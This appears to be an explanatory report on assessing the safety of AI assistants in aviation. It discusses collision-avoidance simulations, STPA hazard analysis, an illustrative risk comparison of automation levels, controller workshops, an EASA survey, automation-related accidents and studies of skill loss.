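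| How the crews respond | Straight paths: TCAS II | Straight paths: ACAS Xa | Turns and changing climb rates: TCAS II | Turns and changing climb rates: ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always, with standard timing | 0.01 | 0 | 39 | 34 |
| Always, with varying timing | 0.2 | 0 | 46 | 49 |
| Ignore 10% of first warnings, but may follow a later one | 12 | 14 | 76 | 95 |
| Ignore 10% of first warnings and never reconsider | 111 | 103 | 195 | 211 |

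*Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters*

In the difficult encounters, replacing TCAS II with ACAS Xa prevents five near-collisions per 10,000 encounters if crews respond perfectly. With TCAS II, crews who ignore one warning in ten and never reconsider have 156 more near-collisions per 10,000 encounters than perfect crews. ACAS Xa no longer performs better than TCAS II once crews behave less predictably. Which system an assessor would choose therefore depends on whether they assume perfect or realistic pilots.

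Stroeve tested a development version of ACAS Xa on encounters that don't reflect real traffic, so his results don't show how well the finished system would perform in real traffic. He suggests that its engineers may have tuned it to conditions without sensor errors, which would make it less robust than simple rules. Developers of AI assistants run the same risk if they train them on data without such errors.

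Small errors could also have large effects. In two runs of the same encounter, slightly different sensor errors led TCAS II to give different advice. The aircraft ended up 1,380 feet apart vertically in one run and 53 feet apart in the other. A single run with average values would have missed one of these outcomes.

The figures for how pilots respond are the weakest input, even though pilots have used TCAS for decades. A European analysis of 1,176 warnings found that, eight seconds after the warning, crews had not followed it or had moved the wrong way in 10 percent of cases, and in 27 percent of cases when the warning was an instruction to climb or descend. At 20 large American airports, crews failed to respond to 38 percent of such instructions. If the two crews decide independently, the chance that both fail to follow the warning is 1 percent using the lowest of these figures and about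 14 percent using the highest.

The crews may not decide independently, either. On straight paths, about 100 of the 103 to 111 near-collisions in the table's last row come from encounters in which both crews ignore the warning. Stroeve set the chance of this at 0.1 × 0.1, which assumes the crews decide independently. In a survey, the most common reason pilots gave for not following a warning was that they could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. In clear weather, this could apply to both crews. If the second crew ignored the warning in 30 percent of the cases where the first did, the number of near-collisions would roughly triple.

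There is far less experience with the remote pilots who fly drones. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) studied ACAS Xu, a version for remotely piloted aircraft, in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*. As the title indicates, the result depends heavily on how analysts model the remote pilot.

Analysts can avoid this problem by using traffic records instead of a behavioural model. Figuet (2023) used extreme value theory to estimate the risk of collision between departures and go-arounds at Zurich. The method uses the closest passes on record to estimate how often even closer ones will occur. It needs fewer assumptions about the traffic, but it can't assess an assistant that nobody has used in service.

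### STPA: looking for unsafe control

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis that needs no probabilities. It assumes that accidents result from inadequate control, which can happen even when nothing breaks. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they draw who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out why each might occur.

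STPA distinguishes four ways a control action can be unsafe. The invented level 2B assistant from earlier, which sends descent clearances to aircraft, can illustrate them.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The assistant sends no clearance to an aircraft that has to descend to avoid crossing traffic |
| Given when it is unsafe | It clears an aircraft to descend through the altitude of another that is climbing |
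| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It sends a sound clearance after the crossing aircraft has come too close |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It keeps an aircraft slow although the one behind is catching up |

In the second case, the controller may have radioed the other aircraft to climb but not yet entered the instruction in the computer. The assistant's calculation is then correct for the traffic it has on record, the controller's instruction was sound, and the radio worked. The fault is that the assistant received no feedback about the spoken instruction, so better training data wouldn't help. The designers could instead stop the assistant from sending clearances into airspace where the controller has just given a spoken instruction.

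The controller's attempt to correct the error can fail too. If her cancellation reaches the cockpit after the crew has begun to descend, they may level off at a dangerous altitude. The analysts would therefore examine "cancel" as a separate control action.

HAZOP, the method used for ISA, examines a process step by step, while STPA examines the control relationships. The case of the distracted controller at Alicante fits the third type in the table, because ISA changed the order when she couldn't see it.

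STPA suits AI assistants because a team can begin with a diagram, long before anyone knows how often users will miss an error. But it may leave the team with dozens of unsafe actions and no indication of how often each will happen. It also can't show whether level 2B is safer than 2A. STPA works well with simulation, which can quantify the scenarios that STPA supplies.

For AI assistants, that second step is still at an early stage. Stroeve and colleagues consider agent-based simulation suitable from technology readiness level 2 onwards and at every level of automation. For ISA, however, they only proposed such a model, and their 2026 assessment was qualitative.

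### An invented comparison of levels 2A and 2B

A short calculation with invented figures can show what a full simulation would have to determine. It adds later barriers to the earlier formula for uncorrected errors. The risk per advisory is *r* = *e* × *m* × *b*, where *e* is the assistant's error rate, *m* is the share of errors the controller misses and *b* is the chance that later barriers, such as the conflict alert and the crew, fail as well. At level 2B, an "advisory" is an action the assistant takes by itself.

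| | Wrong advice (*e*) | Controller misses it (*m*) | Later barriers fail (*b*) | Risk per million advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2A | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Level 2B | 0.0005 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 4 |

The level 2B assistant makes half as many errors, but the risk is four times as high. The controller misses a larger share of its errors because she supervises the assistant instead of approving each proposal. The later barriers also fail more often because the aircraft is already moving when anyone notices the problem.

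For level 2B to carry the same risk as level 2A, its error rate would have to fall to 0.000125, an eighth of the rate at level 2A, because *m* is four times as high and *b* is twice as high. The developers could also keep the error rate at 0.0005 and show the controller each clearance before it goes out. If that brought *m* and *b* back to their values at level 2A, the risk would fall to 0.5 per million.

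Like the earlier formula, this one leaves out the controller's own mistakes, which biases the comparison against level 2B. At level 2A, she may replace a sound proposal with a worse one or approve it too late. Suppose that level 2B prevents some of these mistakes, and that one in 100 of those prevented would have got past the later barriers.

| Controller errors prevented per 10,000 advisories | Total risk at 2A, per million | Total risk at 2B, per million |
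|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |

The balance reverses at three prevented errors per 10,000 advisories, after subtracting the new errors that supervision creates, such as cancelling a sound clearance. The same assistant could therefore reduce safety in a control room where controllers rarely make serious mistakes, because there may not be three to prevent, and improve it on a night shift with one tired controller, where there may be more.

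On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can follow the collision avoidance system's instruction to climb or descend by itself, which removes much of the delay and non-response that dominated Stroeve's results. Autonomy helps here because the crew's failure to act is the largest part of the risk. The same argument may not apply to an assistant that issues routine clearances, since its own errors may be the largest part of the risk.

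### The two assumptions behind the figures

The first assumption is that analysts know how often people miss the assistant's errors. In the earlier example, five of 20 trial participants missed a surprise failure, which left a range of about 9 to 49 percent for the miss rate, *m*. With the other figures unchanged, the risk at level 2B then lies between 0.9 and 4.9 per million. Even leaving aside the controller's own errors, the trial can't show whether level 2B is more dangerous than level 2A. Running a million simulations with *m* fixed at 0.25 wouldn't narrow this range, because more runs reduce only the random error of the simulation.

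Running the model across the whole range is more honest. If level 2B comes out safer even at 49 percent, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision, but if the safer option changes at 10 percent, the team knows which number its next trial has to measure.

The second assumption is that the barriers fail independently. Multiplying *m* by *b* is correct only if *b* describes how the barriers perform in the cases that the controller has missed. Those cases are probably harder than average. Poor visibility, for example, may hide a mistake from both the controller and the crew.

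A shared fault can do more damage. Suppose that 5 percent of the assistant's errors at level 2A come from faulty radar data that the conflict alert also uses, and that in those cases the later barriers fail half the time. The average value of *b* then rises from 0.01 to about 0.035, and the risk rises from 1 to about 3.5 per million, even though the controller catches as many errors as before. The errors caused by faulty radar data now account for most of the risk.

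An agent-based model can represent shared faults better than simply multiplying failure probabilities, because the simulated assistant and the simulated alert can receive the same faulty radar track. But the analysts have to know that both systems use that track. If the supplier of the alert later switches to the assistant's prediction software, the model will still represent the two systems' predictions as separate until someone updates it.

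## Practitioners' reports and the record of automation in service

Any risk model has to make assumptions about how pilots and controllers will use an assistant and how often they will catch its mistakes. People who design or use such systems can judge whether those assumptions fit their work. Service records show what crews and controllers did, but nearly all of these records concern conventional automation.

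### Designers who still see a tool

*Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with 20 people from JARVIS, the project that tested the cockpit assistant AIR-DA. The participants included managers, engineers, AI assurance experts and human factors specialists working on assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. The workshop therefore recorded the concerns of developers, not pilots or controllers.

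The exercise lasted 25 minutes. Participants first spent three minutes writing down their own concerns and three minutes writing down those their teams had reported. They then spent ten minutes in groups of six or seven, discussing an assistant that none of them was working on, and the group that listed the most challenges won a badge. Two human factors experts independently sorted the resulting 103 statements. They agreed poorly on their first 19 topics, so they merged these into 13. Agreement then reached 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

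Human-centred design, mostly meaning how to present information without overwhelming the user, came up 15 times, trust 11, error management 5 and situation awareness 4. These counts are a poor guide to importance, because the competition rewarded a trivial challenge as much as a serious one.

The participants' view of their own products is more informative. They described the products as "a clever tool delivering information" and considered them several steps away from an AI teammate. One participant asked whether anyone wanted a teammate at all. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues conclude that current levels of automation are insufficient for effective teaming. If so, researchers will learn little about level 2B by testing today's products.

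The developers also wanted to know what should happen when the AI is wrong or stops working, and who would then be responsible. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues compared the answers with the National Academies' research agenda, which focuses more on detecting bias and helping an AI recognise its limits than on what to do after a failure.

### What controllers want before they hand over a task

Before CODA's trial in Madrid, the project asked controllers under what conditions they would let an AI take over some of their tasks. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) reports three workshops held between November 2023 and October 2024. Eight controllers took part, four in the first workshop and two in each of the others. All were instructors at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, with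 more than 15 years of experience. The first group discussed which tasks an assistant might take over and which it never should, and the later groups criticised prototypes.

The controllers were willing to delegate routine work, such as straightforward coordination, but not keeping aircraft apart. They pointed out that the same task can be routine or critical depending on the situation. For example, managing a holding pattern becomes more critical as more aircraft join it. A controller may also delay an instruction on purpose, perhaps to wait for a pilot's readback, and the assistant may not know that the delay is deliberate. Veyrié and colleagues conclude that the rules for delegation must depend on both the task and the traffic, and that the controller must be able to refuse any handover.

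In the most active mode of CODA's prototype, the assistant took a task unless the controller vetoed it within five seconds. Controllers called this "much too short" and thought ten seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until the assistant had started it. That may help more than a longer veto period, because a controller who is on the radio for 20 seconds will miss a 15-second window too.

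Controllers wanted five or six minutes' notice of changes in the division of work, since these affect how they plan the traffic. They found three minutes' notice uncomfortable. Veyrié and colleagues add that the assistant should stay in each mode for a minimum time, because it could otherwise keep switching back and forth when traffic is close to a threshold.

The design that came out of the workshops gives the controller a brief explanation of what has changed, which flight it affects, why it is happening now, what will happen if she does nothing and what she can do about it. Further detail is available on request. The controllers also wanted a simple fatigue alert when necessary instead of a continuous readout of their mental state. They suggested a symbol on the radar screen next to any value CODA had changed, so that nobody would mistake it for a colleague's entry.

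One of their comments, "You don't want to lose time by checking," is harder to reconcile with safety. If a controller doesn't check the tasks she delegates, safety depends on the assistant's reliability and on other safeguards. This is a good reason to delegate only tasks where an error does little harm.

The study's eight instructors are enough to show that five seconds is a bad choice, but not that 15 seconds is a good one. Veyrié and colleagues did not measure reaction times, workload or errors, and they present their findings as design requirements that still need testing. The participants may also have been more open to automation than most controllers.

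### EASA's survey of aviation professionals

EASA collected a larger sample in a three-week survey that closed in January 2024. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports 231 valid responses from aviation professionals whose work involved AI or was affected by it. About 80 percent worked in technical areas of the industry and 17 percent for national aviation authorities, but the respondent profile does not separate pilots and controllers from engineers. EASA recruited participants through its AI community and online channels, so people with a strong interest in AI are probably overrepresented.

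Respondents read eight invented scenarios and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance on scales from 1 to 7. An acceptance rating of 1 to 3 counted as rejection, and only respondents who rejected a scenario were asked why. Four of the scenarios directly concern pilots or controllers.

| Scenario | What respondents were asked to accept | Accept | Neutral | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot flies alone with AI support from the ground | AI measuring her bodily reactions to workload | 52% | 13% | 35% |
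| AI monitors the approach | AI starting a go-around by itself, which the pilot can override | 50% | 16% | 34% |
| AI that has long separated the traffic fails after a cyberattack | Being ready to work without it | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| AI controls a sector while a human coordinates traffic in and out | Using the AI as a team member | 58% | 22% | 20% |

*Shares of those who answered each question*

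Berlenga's summary and EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* both state that two thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario, but the detailed results give 171 of 231, or 74 percent. Neither figure shows that most aviation professionals reject AI, because a respondent who accepted seven of the eight scenarios is still counted. A low rating for the third scenario in the table may also reflect a respondent's doubt that she could manage without the AI, rather than an objection to it.

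The average rating across all scenarios and questions was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint of 4, which Berlenga misstates as 3.5. The cyberattack scenario averaged 3.62, slightly below the midpoint. In that scenario, controllers practised in a simulator every three months and had to intervene about once a year. Even so, those who rejected the scenario most often asked for regular manual practice, and some wanted it every week.

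Respondents who rejected the automatic go-around mostly wanted human oversight. Some objected that the decision to land depends on more than the measurements the AI would use, and one expected more unnecessary go-arounds. The survey can't show how often that would happen.

The survey also asked who should be held responsible if the AI in the fourth scenario let two aircraft come too close. Only 13 percent chose the human controller, while 34 percent chose the organisation providing air traffic control. The liability analysis for the Alicante assistant suggested that courts may decide differently. One respondent feared that "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine".

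### Three accidents with conventional automation

Accident reports describe what people did in real danger. The automation in the accidents below used fixed rules, not machine learning. But the crews and controllers had problems that could also arise with an AI assistant, including automation whose authority was hidden from them, a sudden handover of control and conflicting instructions.

**Boeing 737 MAX.** Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings. Pilots could counter MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, but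 it activated again five seconds after they released the switches. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed over control.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. According to the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators (2019), the company had also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction quickly and correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not the false sensor reading that caused it. The test pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and the speed and altitude alerts that distracted the real crews.

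In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France 447, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at night while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

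According to the final report of the French investigators, the BEA (2012), the stall warning may have confused the crew because it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated the sensor data as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning came back.

In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing 71 people. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the airliner's collision avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, while the cargo aircraft's system issued one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller did not know what instructions the two systems had issued.

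| Accident | Human factors | Machine factors | Surrounding system | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Crews did not identify the problem in time among several alarms | One bad sensor could trigger strong, repeated commands | No mention in the manual, wrong assumption about pilots' response | MCAS compares both sensors, acts once per event and leaves pilots enough control; simulator training |
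| Air France 447 | Startle, and nobody recognised the stall | Autopilot disconnected suddenly; stall warning stopped and restarted | Little practice in flying by hand at high altitude | Different speed sensors; more training in stalls and manual flying |
| Überlingen | Late detection; one crew followed the controller | Advice did not reach the controller | One controller at work, visual conflict alert and telephone lines out of service, contradictory rules | Clear rule to follow the system over the controller; software better at reversing its advice |

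The fixes include changes to design, training and procedures, which supports assessing the operation as a whole. Some are only partly effective. For example, two decades after the Überlingen accident, crews still fail to follow a substantial share of collision warnings, according to the figures used in Stroeve's simulations.

However, investigators select these cases by their outcome. An accident report can show that a sudden handover contributed to a crash, but not how often crews cope with one. The BEA looked at 13 earlier cases of unreliable speed readings at cruising altitude, and the crews kept control in all of them. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. A near-collision over Japan in January 2001 had involved the same conflict between a controller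 and a collision avoidance system as the Überlingen accident.

Knowing the outcome can also influence how people explain an accident, and investigators may disagree. After Ethiopia's final report on Flight 302, the NTSB and the BEA both objected that it paid too little attention to the crew's actions. Airlines can supplement accident reports with line operations safety audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record errors and how crews deal with them. Crews may be more careful when observed, but these audits include flights on which nothing went wrong.

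### Automation that takes control in an emergency

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service on F-16 fighters since 2014. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has done nothing by about a second and a half before a crash would become unavoidable, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot can override it and gets control back afterwards.

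In a well-documented case from 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and his aircraft went into a steep dive. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive as the student was regaining consciousness. By mid-2019, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had credited the system with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots in seven such events.

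These saves are stronger evidence than most reports of a safety system's success. It is usually hard to know what would have happened without the system, but this one activates only when the pilot has almost no chance left to recover alone. However, the count excludes unnecessary activations and doesn't measure whether the system makes pilots complacent, as the National Academies warned it might.

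Both Auto GCAS and the original MCAS could move the controls without the pilot's approval. An unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS usually spoils a manoeuvre, whereas an unnecessary nose-down command from MCAS soon after take-off can kill everyone on board. Auto GCAS also has a single, narrow task, and its developers prioritised avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot over preventing collisions. The argument for letting a machine act when the person has no time therefore also requires that a mistaken action do little damage.

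Emergency autoland has a much shorter record. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 became the first aircraft to land with Garmin's system in a real emergency. The aircraft had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to The Air Current, it suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Autoland activated automatically, selected an airport near Denver and flew there, broadcasting the aircraft's position and a "pilot incapacitation" message.

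The pilots were conscious. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that they put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. This was reasonable because lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgement without the pilot noticing. But controllers heard that the crew was incapacitated. The Federal Aviation Administration said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). Controllers therefore had no easy way to learn that someone on board could still take over. An assistant that reports on its user's condition should distinguish what it has measured from what it has inferred.

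The aircraft dated from 1984. Blackhawk Aerospace had installed Autoland in February 2025 and said that the landing moved the technology from theoretical to proven, King Air Magazine reports. The landing does show that the system can work in a real emergency, even on an old aircraft. But with one success in one attempt, the true success rate could be as low as 5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, so evidence of reliability still has to come mainly from certification tests. It is also less clear than in the F-16 cases that automation prevented a crash, since the pilots might have landed safely themselves. Much of the public account comes from the operator and the manufacturer. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that Garmin confirmed the activation and promised further details later.

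### Skill loss in routine work

Controllers in CODA's workshops recommended only moderate use of the assistant so that they would keep their skills. Medicine offers some of the first evidence that skills may decline after people start working with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 examinations, then used the AI for some examinations but not others.

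The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). In the three months afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the study can't establish that the AI caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or centres to start using AI, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways the analysis missed. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have found less because they were busier. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive without the AI to highlight suspicious areas,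 which could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Pilots may lose some skills faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their basic control of the aircraft had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. If the same applies to controllers, an assistant that solves conflicts may weaken their ability to notice conflicts early more than their ability to give instructions.

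A control centre could test this more rigorously than the Polish study did. It could record how early controllers detect conflicts, starting months before the assistant is introduced and continuing on days when the assistant is switched off. It could also compare its results with those from a similar centre without the assistant to see how much of any change came from heavier traffic or new staff.
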